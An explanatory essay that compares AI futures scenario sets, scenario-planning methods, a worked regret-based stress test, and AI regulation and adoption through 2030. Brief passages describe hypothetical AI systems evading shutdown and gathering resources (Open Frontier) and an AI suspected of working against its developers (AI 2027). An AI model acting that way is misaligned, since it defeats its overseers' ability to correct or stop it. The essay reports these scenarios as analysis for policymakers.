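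The grid shows how much workers' readiness matters. If AI advances rapidly, unemployment jumps when workers are unprepared, while training limits the damage when they are ready. None of the four scenarios is simply a best case. In Supercharged Progress, the world economy grows by nearly 10% a year, but wages fall steeply in most sectors.

A grid with two factors has to leave out or play down everything else that could matter. None of the World Economic Forum's four futures depends on whether AI stays under control or on a war that cuts off the supply of chips. Wright and Goodwin point out in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* that a team could produce quite different scenarios by picking two other uncertainties. The method therefore tends to make the range of futures look narrower than it is.

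### Morphological analysis

Planners who want more than two factors can use morphological analysis, which crosses the possible values of several factors and discards the combinations that make no sense. Crossing *n* factors with *k* possible values each gives *k*ⁿ combinations, so five factors with two values each give 32, and six factors with five values each give 15,625.

Planners don't have to read through all 512 futures, because they can check the factors in pairs. Nine yes-or-no factors form 36 pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, so there are 144 combinations to check. Each combination they reject rules out a quarter of the 512 futures.

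The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published an unusually full account of how it built its scenarios. Its researchers began with 25 factors that could change important decisions. They kept nine that were fairly independent of one another, including whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research and whether 20 or more countries sign a binding safety agreement. They dropped job losses because these depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

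The researchers then ruled out four combinations:

- an all-out AI race between the American and Chinese governments, without AI that greatly speeds up AI research
- one developer at least a year ahead of everyone else while the United States is less than a year ahead of China, unless there is an international agreement
- no reliable way to align very advanced AI, in a world where AI research has not been automated
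- powerful open-weight models that nobody misuses on a large scale

Together these four rules reduce the 512 combinations to 210. The researchers sorted these into about ten broad types, which they later turned into five scenarios with alternative endings.

Only the rule about the leading developer rules out something close to a contradiction. The rule about the race rests on a guess that governments would not compete so hard over less powerful AI, but they might if they expected it to become powerful. The researchers thought harmless open-weight models were plausible but left them out because misuse seemed more relevant to policymakers. Someone who saw only the finished scenarios could easily conclude that publishing powerful models always leads to harm.

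### How the British government got from 32 futures to five

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) combined morphological analysis with workshops. Officials developed the scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, consulting more than 70 experts. They chose five critical uncertainties, or factors that greatly affect the outcome and whose course is unknown: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and who can use it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

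Two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty gave 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and removed the implausible combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, rather than the five most likely. The final stories were somewhat less extreme than these combinations, since their published scores include many 2s, 3s and 4s.

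Officials left out any largely benign future and assumed no new British policy because they wanted every scenario to give policymakers problems to solve. This makes sense for testing policies, but it means the 2023 set is not a balanced picture of what AI might bring.

The June 2026 update treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty instead of part of adoption, and adds a more favourable scenario, Augmented Growth. The Government Office for Science gives each scenario these scores:

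| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is not always good, since a 5 for job losses means AI replaces many workers. Even a 1 for adoption means people use AI widely.

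AI is equally limited in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, legal worries and public opposition restrict what organisations let AI do, and defences mostly keep up with attacks. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of chips, while open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones. British companies can adapt good AI cheaply and depend less on American suppliers. Criminals benefit too, running automated hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems that gather resources and evade shutdown. The economy grows faster than in Slow Burn, but more junior staff and middle managers lose their jobs.

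Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also assume the same level of AI capability. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or more. In Augmented Growth, most companies use it to produce more instead of cutting staff, partly because computing power is scarce and partly because law and custom keep people involved. Unemployment stays stable and real wages rise as fast as they did in the 2000s. The economy could grow by as much as a third during the 2030s, or just under 3% a year. The office calls this a boom, but it is far below the 10–20% a year that Amodei discusses.

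In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market for advanced AI. Only half of the office workers who lose their jobs find new ones. People then spend less, which cancels out almost all the growth expected from AI. This is a milder version of Citrini's slump, and comparing it with Augmented Growth shows that the same AI could produce either result.

Take-Off is the only scenario with the most capable AI and the only one that scores 1 for security. A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems, and the public gets versions about six months behind. Officials dismiss safety concerns because they fear losing to China.

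The 2023 set had two scenarios with a capability score of 5. One scored 1 for safety and the other scored 4, so a department could compare very advanced but unreliable AI with very advanced AI that seemed fairly safe. The update merged them, leaving the 2026 set with no future in which superhuman AI does what people want, which is the outcome Amodei and Altman hope for. A department that used only these five scenarios could not test its plans against that outcome.

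### How the OECD and the Centre for Future Generations divide up the future

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a simpler set of four scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) varies only what AI can do. In 2030, AI can do tasks that take people hours if progress stalls, hours or days if it slows, and about a month if it continues. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks.

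Hobbs and colleagues divide AI capability into nine areas, including language, creativity and handling physical objects, and score each from 1 to 5. They also describe two variants of each scenario, and in several of these AI develops unevenly. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems improve rapidly in other areas but remain poor at learning and remembering. This detail is useful to a school or hospital, which may care more about one ability than about the average. But the OECD set would put two countries with the same AI in the same scenario even if their unemployment rates were very different.

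The slowest OECD future is also much slower than the slowest British one. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and included a future in which AI plateaus at roughly its level at that time. In Slow Burn, the slowest British future, AI in 2030 is still substantially better than in 2026. A company that has borrowed heavily because it expects AI to improve would learn more from the OECD plateau.

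*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. It arranges them by how fast AI improves and how few organisations control its development. Unlike the British set, these are year-by-year stories with points where events could take different paths.

In The Plateau, for example, AI progress has nearly stopped by 2027, and a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on one last enormous training run. In the first ending, the run disappoints. AI shares crash and start-ups close, but cheap AI tools keep spreading, and people have time to adapt. In the second, the run succeeds. Four months later, a rival publishes a model that is nearly as good, with protections against misuse. By December 2027, a research group has removed those protections, and a wave of automated hacking hits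 small companies and city governments. Most people other than investors end up better off in the first ending.

Some of the same people worked on several of the four sets. Hobbs drafted the OECD paper, advised on the British update and contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' project. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also advised the Centre, which used that scenario's computing estimates to set upper limits for its own. All four sets include a future with very rapid progress, but their agreement is weaker evidence that such a future is plausible than it would be if the teams had worked independently.

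### Stress-testing a retraining programme

A stress test checks how a plan would perform in each of several futures. Suppose the British government is considering a £10 billion programme to retrain office workers whose jobs AI might take. It could also do nothing, or start with a £2 billion pilot and expand it if office unemployment rises. The table gives invented figures for the net benefit of each option compared with doing nothing, in billions of pounds.

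| Future | Do nothing | Full programme | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 0 | −7 | −1 |
| Open Frontier | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Take-Off | 0 | −9 | −2 |

The full programme wastes money in Slow Burn because few people need it. It does even worse in Take-Off, where AI soon learns the jobs people have retrained for. It does best in Transformation Economy, where many people need new work and some jobs that require physical presence remain.

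One way to compare the options is by regret, the difference between what an option achieves in a given future and what the best option would have achieved there. In Augmented Growth, the full programme scores highest with 8 and the pilot scores 5, so the pilot's regret is 8 − 5 = 3.

| Future | Do nothing | Full programme | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 3 | 0 | 1 |
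| Augmented Growth | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Transformation Economy | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Take-Off | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| **Largest regret** | **12** | **9** | **5** |

The pilot is not the best option in any of the five futures, but it is never more than £5 billion short of the best. A government that wanted to avoid a large mistake would choose it. This comparison doesn't need probabilities, although a government that was nearly certain Transformation Economy would happen would be foolish to choose the pilot.

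The result depends on whether the pilot can expand quickly. In Transformation Economy, jobs disappear suddenly from 2029. If the government took two years to hire enough trainers, the pilot's benefit in that scenario might fall from 7 to 2. The pilot's largest regret would then be 10, and the full programme would be the safer choice. The officials should therefore find out how fast they could expand the pilot before they argue about which future is coming.

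The result also depends on which futures are in the set. Without Transformation Economy, the largest regret would be 8 for doing nothing and 9 for the full programme, so doing nothing would look better than the full programme, which beat it when that scenario was included. Someone who dislikes a policy can make it fail a stress test by choosing which scenarios to include.

Officials who don't trust such precise figures can rank the results instead. Wright and colleagues describe a method that ranks every combination of option and future from best to worst, then adds up the ranks for each option, so the lowest total is best. With the 15 results in the first table, and tied results sharing their average rank, the full programme narrowly wins with 37, against 38 for the pilot and 45 for doing nothing. Ranks don't show how large the losses are, which helps the full programme because it has the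 two worst results. Adding up the ranks also gives every future the same weight, which is close to assuming that all five are equally likely.

The Government Office for Science recommends using stress tests to improve policies as well as choose between them. The losses in Take-Off suggest paying people an income in that future instead of training them, and the losses in Slow Burn suggest tying spending to the number of jobs lost. Officials would also need to decide which figures to watch for signs of each future. The office suggests testing plans against shocks too, such as the failure of a safety check that everyone expected to work.

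Britain's health department has adapted the scenarios. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about what each would mean for patients and staff. That is reasonable if the department mainly wants to prepare for powerful AI. But it dropped both scenarios in which progress slows, and a plan that relies on AI to relieve a shortage of nurses is most likely to fail in those.

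### One good ending and one bad one

The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge after a single committee vote, and nearly everything before it is the same in both. This is a good way to show what one decision might change, but not how much the decision would matter if AI progress were slower or the leading company had no Chinese rival. A set of contrasting futures is better for exploring those questions because it varies several conditions at once, though this makes it harder to tell which condition made the difference.

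Commentators' stories have the advantage of being more detailed. *AI 2027* states how many copies of each model are running and how much they speed up research, so a critic can dispute the numbers. The British Take-Off scenario has a similar plot, but covers the same acceleration in a sentence about automated research leading to rapid improvement. Officials can read all five British scenarios in an afternoon, but learn little about how the world gets from 2026 to any of them.

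Planners have long warned against giving managers just one good scenario and one bad one. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001) explains that Wack thought managers would plan for the midpoint. Suppose a translation company hears that AI will either cut its sales by 60% or raise them by 20%. It may plan for a 20% fall, even though neither scenario gives any reason to expect one. With that plan, the company would go bankrupt if sales fell by 60% and have to turn customers away if they rose by 20%.

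Adding a middle scenario doesn't help if all three lie along one line from bad to good, because managers will assume that the middle one is the most likely. The OECD's four futures have no exact midpoint, but they carry some of this risk because an official could easily mistake "slows" and "continues" for the realistic ones. Hobbs and colleagues attach no probabilities to any of the four.

Wack preferred three scenarios and never wanted more than four. One would follow what managers already believed, to show them how fragile their assumptions were, and the others would describe worlds that worked differently. The British set exceeds his limit, but its Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios differ in the way he wanted. They have different answers to who controls AI and what employers do with it, so nobody can average them.

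Wright and Goodwin agree that scenarios should not simply be good or bad futures, but they still use extremes. They suggest that a team start from its organisation's aims and name the best and worst results the organisation could plausibly get. The team then makes both results more extreme and asks what could cause them, repeating this until nobody can think of a plausible cause. If the city council aims to answer letters within ten days, its staff may first imagine a delay of a month. When asked how the delay could reach six months, they might realise that an AI supplier could cut them off after everyone who knew the old system had left.

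Wright and Goodwin cite an experiment in which people thought of more causes for an event when they imagined it had already happened. Barak's essay uses the same technique to explore how AI might have gone wrong by 2030. Stories with extreme endings can therefore help planners find dangers they would miss by reasoning forward from the present, even if a pair of such stories is a poor basis for a plan.

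### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

The evidence that scenario planning helps is thin. *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking* reports that Chermack and Nimon found effects on participants' decision-making styles, but a different style does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Phelps and colleagues found signs in 2001 that companies using scenarios performed better, but they had only two small samples and could not rule out other explanations, such as well-managed companies being more likely to try scenario planning.

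Most other accounts come from people who practise the method or sell it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock complained that consultants, when asked for proof, had offered only flattering anecdotes. Shell's success before the 1973 oil crisis is the best-known example, and much of the story comes from Wack, who ran the work. Shell also did well in 1981, when it sold its spare oil shortly before prices collapsed, while competitors were stockpiling. But strategy+business, a management magazine, notes that Shell often seemed to ignore its own scenarios, and that it made some very expensive investments in the 1970s and 1980s that the scenarios might have helped it avoid.

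Scenario planning may also do harm. People tend to find a chain of events more likely once they have imagined it in detail. Wright and Goodwin therefore worry that writing scenarios can make a team overconfident and strengthen the assumptions it started with. They recommend writing several conflicting stories and inviting outsiders who disagree with the team. They also favour plans that an organisation can expand, shrink or insure, or that spread its risks, because such plans do not depend on imagining the right future.

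Even good scenarios can go unused. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026) describes an American transport company whose managers had lively discussions about electric trucks but were reluctant to show top executives their scenarios, which sounded like fiction. At a city water utility, planners produced a varied set of futures for supply and demand, but most operational managers did not know what to do with them. Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less brilliant than its early ones, but they affected decisions more because senior leaders took more responsibility for them. Shell still had to train its staff and redesign its whole planning system before the method became established.

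## What the scenarios assume about regulation

Governments can pass laws that change the future they are planning for, so anyone who writes about AI in 2030 has to assume something about what governments will do. That assumption affects what readers can conclude from a scenario. British officials left their own government's policy out of their scenarios. The AI Futures Project leaves government slowdowns out of its forecast dates, but the turning point of its *AI 2027* is a decision about a slowdown, and its *AI 2040* recommends one.

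### Leaving British policy out

The Government Office for Science assumes no new British policy in its scenarios so that officials can estimate the effect of introducing one. For example, if unemployment among office workers reaches 10% in a scenario and officials estimate that a retraining programme would lower it to 7%, they can attribute the reduction of three percentage points to the programme. If the 10% already allowed for such a programme, they would be counting its benefits twice.

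Other governments are active in these scenarios. In Slow Burn, they use trade controls to limit access to what AI developers need. In Open Frontier, Western rules have little influence over the leading Chinese systems. In Transformation Economy, the US government steers the leading AI companies without owning them. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents persuade allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, to agree on safety standards. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so this scenario seems to include some British policy.

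The scenarios show what Britain might face if other countries acted in these ways and its own government did nothing more, so they aren't forecasts of what is likely to happen. In Transformation Economy, for example, unemployment rises to recession levels and tax revenue falls, and a real government would almost certainly respond, well or badly. The office also warns that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm without government intervention. This is a reason to consider intervening, but it isn't evidence of whether governments will.

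This method suits a medium-sized country, which can treat American and Chinese policy as given. It would not work for the United States, because removing US policy would remove most of Take-Off, which depends on the US government controlling access to the best AI and racing against China.

### Dates that assume nobody slows AI down

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones, such as the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather give up its human programmers than stop using AI to program. For a long time it was unclear whether the forecasts took into account that governments might slow AI down. The project's supporting documents implied that they did, but its forecasters had not thought much about the question, and some had assumed that the forecasts did not.

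In August 2026 the project's forecasters decided that their dates would assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. They thought this would be more informative than estimating how likely various slowdowns were. The dates are therefore conditional forecasts, meaning they predict what will happen if that assumption holds.

The condition can make a large difference. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that superintelligence is feasible by the end of 2030, and that governments would stop it in a quarter of those cases. The probability that it actually arrives by then is

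0.4 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.3

A forecaster who gives superintelligence a conditional probability of 0.4 may hold the same views as one who gives it an overall probability of 0.3. If so, a newspaper that reported the 0.4 without its condition would overstate the chance of superintelligence by a third.

Two people can also give the same ordinary forecast for different reasons. One might think superintelligence has a 0.3 chance of being feasible and that governments will never interfere. The other might put feasibility at 0.6, with a 0.5 chance that governments would stop it. Both forecast 0.3, but the second thinks much depends on governments being ready to act. A minister would learn more from the separate estimates than from the combined figure, which is a good argument for the project's decision.

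If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2030, that alone would reveal little about whether governments prevented it. In the original example, it fails to arrive in 70 cases out of 100. It was not feasible in 60 of them, and governments stopped it in the other 10. Anyone who knows only that it hasn't arrived should put the chance that governments prevented it at one in seven. To say more, they would have to look at what governments had done.

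Governments are also more likely to delay AI than to stop it for good. A one-year delay would move superintelligence from 2030 to 2031, or from 2027 to 2028, which is still before the end of the decade. The AI Futures Project's updated model simulates the leading company's training runs, so it can estimate how much a limit on computing power would slow progress. Much like the British scenarios, its dates can then serve as a baseline for estimating a policy's effect.

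### A turning point and a proposal

In *AI 2027*, company leaders and officials vote on whether to stop using an AI they suspect of working against them, and the vote decides which ending follows. Readers who accept the rest of the story can conclude that this decision matters enormously, but the story doesn't show how likely each result is. The 6–4 vote to continue doesn't mean there is a 60% chance of a race.

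Presenting two endings may also make them look equally achievable. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the race ending as the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". If that is right, a different vote would probably only have delayed the disaster.

Ordinary regulation has little part in this turning point. A small committee, not a regulator applying an existing law, makes the decision using the evidence it happens to have. *AI 2027* is therefore more useful for thinking about an emergency than for judging a bill in 2026. If an earlier law had required the company to keep its models thinking in English, for example, the committee would have had much better evidence.

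Some readers have taken *AI 2027* for advocacy, since its better ending begins with outside oversight. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in a note that they weren't trying to make their prediction come true and hoped it wouldn't. The scenario can still influence officials, intentionally or not, because showing a disaster and a less disastrous alternative implies what they should do.

*AI 2040* recommends a treaty between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Astral Codex Ten describes it as a wish list and road map. A critic can fairly argue that the treaty would fail or do harm. If governments will probably never sign it, the plan is less useful, but that doesn't refute the recommendation.

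The project doesn't expect governments to sign it either. TIMEWELL's *ai 2040 forecast explained* gives the authors' estimate of Plan A's likelihood as 3–15%, a little below the 5–20% reported elsewhere. They think the most likely course is a full-speed race, which they call Plan D and put at 25–50%. The other possibilities they describe are sabotaging China's AI projects, using part of an American lead to work on safety, and halting development of more capable AI indefinitely.

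A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan assumed, without saying so, that by 2028 American leaders would believe that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy is inseparable from policy towards China. The reader thought most politicians saw AI and China as unrelated subjects. This is a fair objection to a plan that depends on the next president. A recommendation can assume that a government will choose well once it understands the problem, but someone still has to explain how it will come to understand it.

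### Warnings that prevent what they predict

According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the US vice president, JD Vance. If officials read about a disastrous race and prevent it, the prediction will be self-defeating, meaning that it will turn out to be wrong because people acted on it.

Sometimes any number a forecaster publishes will be wrong. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 40% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act, and they act only when a trusted forecaster puts the chance above 30%. If the forecaster publishes a number above 30%, governments act and the chance falls to 10%. If the forecaster publishes 30% or lower, they do nothing and the chance stays at 40%.

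A consistent forecast may exist if governments respond more gradually. Suppose every percentage point in the published forecast leads to precautions that lower the risk by half a point, starting from 40%. The forecaster then needs a number *p* for which

p = 40 − 0.5p

which gives about 26.7%. But to calculate it, the forecaster has to know how governments respond to forecasts, and that may be harder to predict than the technology.

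It is simpler to publish two conditional forecasts, 40% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act. Both can be right whatever governments choose, but only the one whose condition is met can be checked against what happens.

This makes it hard to judge a forecaster's record. If governments heed ten separate warnings of this kind, about one disaster will happen. Someone who goes by the published 40% will expect four and conclude that the forecaster exaggerated badly. A more careful judge might exclude all ten because governments acted, but would then be judging the forecaster only on warnings that governments ignored.

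The argument is also a convenient excuse, since anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say the warning worked. Forecasters can guard against this by saying in advance which actions would reduce the risk, and roughly by how much. A law that takes effect after the predicted date, or that nobody enforces, could not have prevented the disaster. Anyone judging the forecast can also check the parts that policy has hardly affected, such as how well AI does on a particular set of tasks. If AI fell far short of the abilities the predicted disaster required, regulation probably didn't prevent it.

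For some harms, researchers can compare countries that acted with countries that didn't, but they can't do this for human extinction. If unemployment soared only in countries without retraining programmes, for example, both the warning about job losses and the programmes would look sensible.

Predictions can also help bring about what they describe. A government that reads that a race with China is unavoidable may decide to join one. The same document could also prompt efforts to prevent the disaster it describes, so it isn't obvious whether a widely read scenario of disaster makes the disaster more or less likely.

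### The dispute over RCP8.5

Climate scientists have argued for years about RCP8.5, a scenario that many people read as a forecast. It is one of four pathways that researchers developed around 2010 to describe how greenhouse gases might build up by 2100, and it is named for the extra energy the climate system would be gaining by then, 8.5 watts per square metre. Emissions in RCP8.5 keep rising through the century because coal use grows enormously and governments adopt no new climate policies. The result is warming of very roughly 4–5°C.

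The climate scenario RCP8.5 came from the high end of the scenarios without climate policy. Many later studies and news reports nevertheless called it "business as usual", which suggested that the world would follow it unless something changed.

In 2020 the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that it was misleading to treat the emissions scenario RCP8.5 as the expected course. RCP8.5 required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, although clean energy was getting cheaper. They thought existing policies pointed to warming of around 3°C. They had no objection to studying RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case, but thought that expecting it distorted planning and could make people feel that cutting emissions was hopeless.

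Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year in the journal *PNAS*. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it was still useful for studying risks up to the middle of the century. They also pointed out that warming could release carbon from natural sources that the models left out, so carbon dioxide levels in the atmosphere might follow a high pathway even if human emissions didn't.

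The critics have the better argument about 2100. The four pathways had hardly separated by 2020, so a close match up to then is weak evidence of which one the world will follow for the next 80 years. But the defenders are right that it can make sense to plan for an unlikely pathway. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know what severe warming would do, even if milder warming is more likely. Much of the trouble came from the label "business as usual".

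The dispute also shows how hard it is to tell whether a warning was heeded or mistaken. Expected emissions fell partly because governments supported wind and solar power, and partly because the projected growth in coal had been doubtful from the start. The emissions figures alone are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

Readers of AI scenarios could repeat both mistakes. The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge only in late 2027, so even a perfect match with events up to 2026 would not show which ending was more likely. And if people quote the AI Futures Project's dates without the condition that AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible", readers could mistake them for a "business as usual" forecast.

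The comparison with climate scenarios is limited because many countries had climate policies by 2020, so a world without them was already unrealistic. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, thinks a full-speed race is the most likely course for AI. Whether that assumption is realistic depends on how much governments are doing to slow AI down.

### Europe's rules and their timetable

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most comprehensive AI law. It bans some uses of AI, sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses and regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists social scoring among the banned uses, and software that sorts job applications or marks exams among the high-risk uses.

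The EU amended the law in 2026, mainly to give companies and governments more time. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, sets out the new timetable.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement |
| December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material |
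| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that the EU already regulates |

The delay is partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on how AI providers manage quality, appeared in October 2026. The Commission hasn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It recommends a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give companies the same legal assurance of compliance as following a standard would.

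The rules for hiring and lending were originally due in August 2026, so companies have gained 16 months to comply. If the length of tasks that AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 22-fold in that time. A duty to check recruitment software for discrimination makes sense however good the software gets, but rules written for software that ranks applications may be a poor fit for an agent that runs the whole personnel department.

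In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the law demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments gave companies more time without fixing this. A company that found the rules unworkable in 2026 may still find them unworkable in 2027.

The rules on general-purpose models already apply, and for anyone worried about losing control of AI, they matter more than the rules on recruitment. But work on standards has been slow. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the EU and its allies have common safety standards for the most capable AI by 2030. That looks ambitious, because the EU alone needed more than three years to get its first standard under the AI Act.

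### The American position

The US government has mostly avoided binding rules, though it has become more interested in testing AI. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a crackdown on state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations than any other state since 2016.

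Six months later, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Cameron (2026) treats this as a sharp change of course. Another order followed in September, along with an agreement between the government and AI companies. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vance presented both as a way to work with the companies instead of regulating them.

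Reviewing models before release could help prevent misuse by the public. It would do much less about the danger in *AI 2027*, where the company uses its most worrying model for internal AI research before the public can use anything like it. By the time a government tester saw such a model, it might already have helped design its successor. To catch the problem earlier, inspectors would have to examine models when companies first use them for their own research.

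A 30-day review also delays a product more than it delays research, since the company can start on its next model while it waits. The assumption that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible therefore fits current American policy reasonably well. If the chance that governments would stop superintelligence were one in ten instead of one in four, the forecast in the earlier example would rise from 0.3 to 0.36. But American policy changed noticeably between December 2025 and June 2026, and it may not stay the same until 2030.

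### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". The names differ because Trump dislikes the term AI and wants to replace it with "super intelligence". The difference is harmless in an announcement, but a treaty that limited superintelligence would need to define the term, which could mean every chatbot or only systems far beyond human experts.

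The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to introduce new guardrails, because they might make the United States lose its lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had publicly said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning.

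Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But the United States had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China just before the meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new limits among the strains on the relationship.

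These agreements are far less demanding than the treaty in *AI 2040*, under which each country would inspect the other's data centres. A warning channel helps only if a government notices an incident and chooses to report it, and a country hiding a dangerous project could keep quiet. The promise about military decisions is similarly weak, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a target or merely approved the computer's suggestion.

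The talks could still be a first step. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreements limiting long-range missiles and missile defences nine years later, in 1972. At that pace, a first step in 2026 would lead to a deal in 2035. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal, so the two governments would have to move about twice as fast as Washington and Moscow did.

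### Prospects for global rules

International rules look further off. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A global agreement without the United States would leave out most of the companies that build the leading models.

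Talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly such rules can develop. Government experts began meeting in Geneva under a UN convention in 2014, and countries have long disagreed about whether any rules should be binding.

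## What the scenarios assume about adoption

Without binding rules, companies can build better AI quickly, but it doesn't change the economy until people use it, which may take far longer. A scenario that describes a boom or a slump in 2030 therefore depends on three separate claims about what AI can do, how much people use it, and how that use affects output, jobs and wages.

Suppose AI can handle 60% of an insurer's claims as well as the staff do. The insurer fears lawsuits, so it lets AI handle only 10%. Staff check those decisions, which takes half as long as making them, so the company saves 5% of its work on claims. If the staff use the spare time to clear a backlog, customers get their money sooner, but the country's measured output hardly changes. Someone who knew only the 60% figure would expect a far larger effect.

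### From capability to boom in a year or two

Many scenarios describe AI capabilities in detail and assume that economic effects follow very soon afterwards. In the UK Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, economic growth matches the post-war boom and unemployment is above recession levels by 2030, about a year after AI overtakes human experts. The Office attributes this speed to an arms race and economic pressure, and says that physical and regulatory constraints have mostly not been an issue. In Transformation Economy, large companies need hardly any human staff about a year after AI learns to do most remote work. *AI 2027* allows roughly two years between an AI that is better than any human at AI research and cures for most diseases.

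The slump in the Citrini scenario is also quick, but the scenario at least describes how companies bring it about, by using AI to bargain with suppliers and then cutting staff. Critics can ask whether real companies would behave that way. Scenarios that skip this step give them much less to examine.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticize writers on AGI for treating it as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Institutions slow things down, but they also settle questions that better AI does not, such as who pays when an automated decision ruins someone.

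### The case for decades

The best-known argument for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay by two computer scientists at Princeton. Despite the title, they expect AI to have profound effects, and they compare it to electricity. They do not expect AI progress to stall, but they say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

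Their argument starts from the premise that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. The process has four stages. Developers build a model, then turn it into useful products. Users then learn to work with those products, and finally organisations and laws change to make the most of them.

Different things limit the speed of each stage. Hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models for nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically. OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers to help them use AI for advice on pesticides. The last stage can be the slowest. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

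The next premise is that many of these limits lie outside the technology, so better AI can't remove them. For example, a model that improves its own design still can't reform an aviation authority. The last premise is that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change the economy. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

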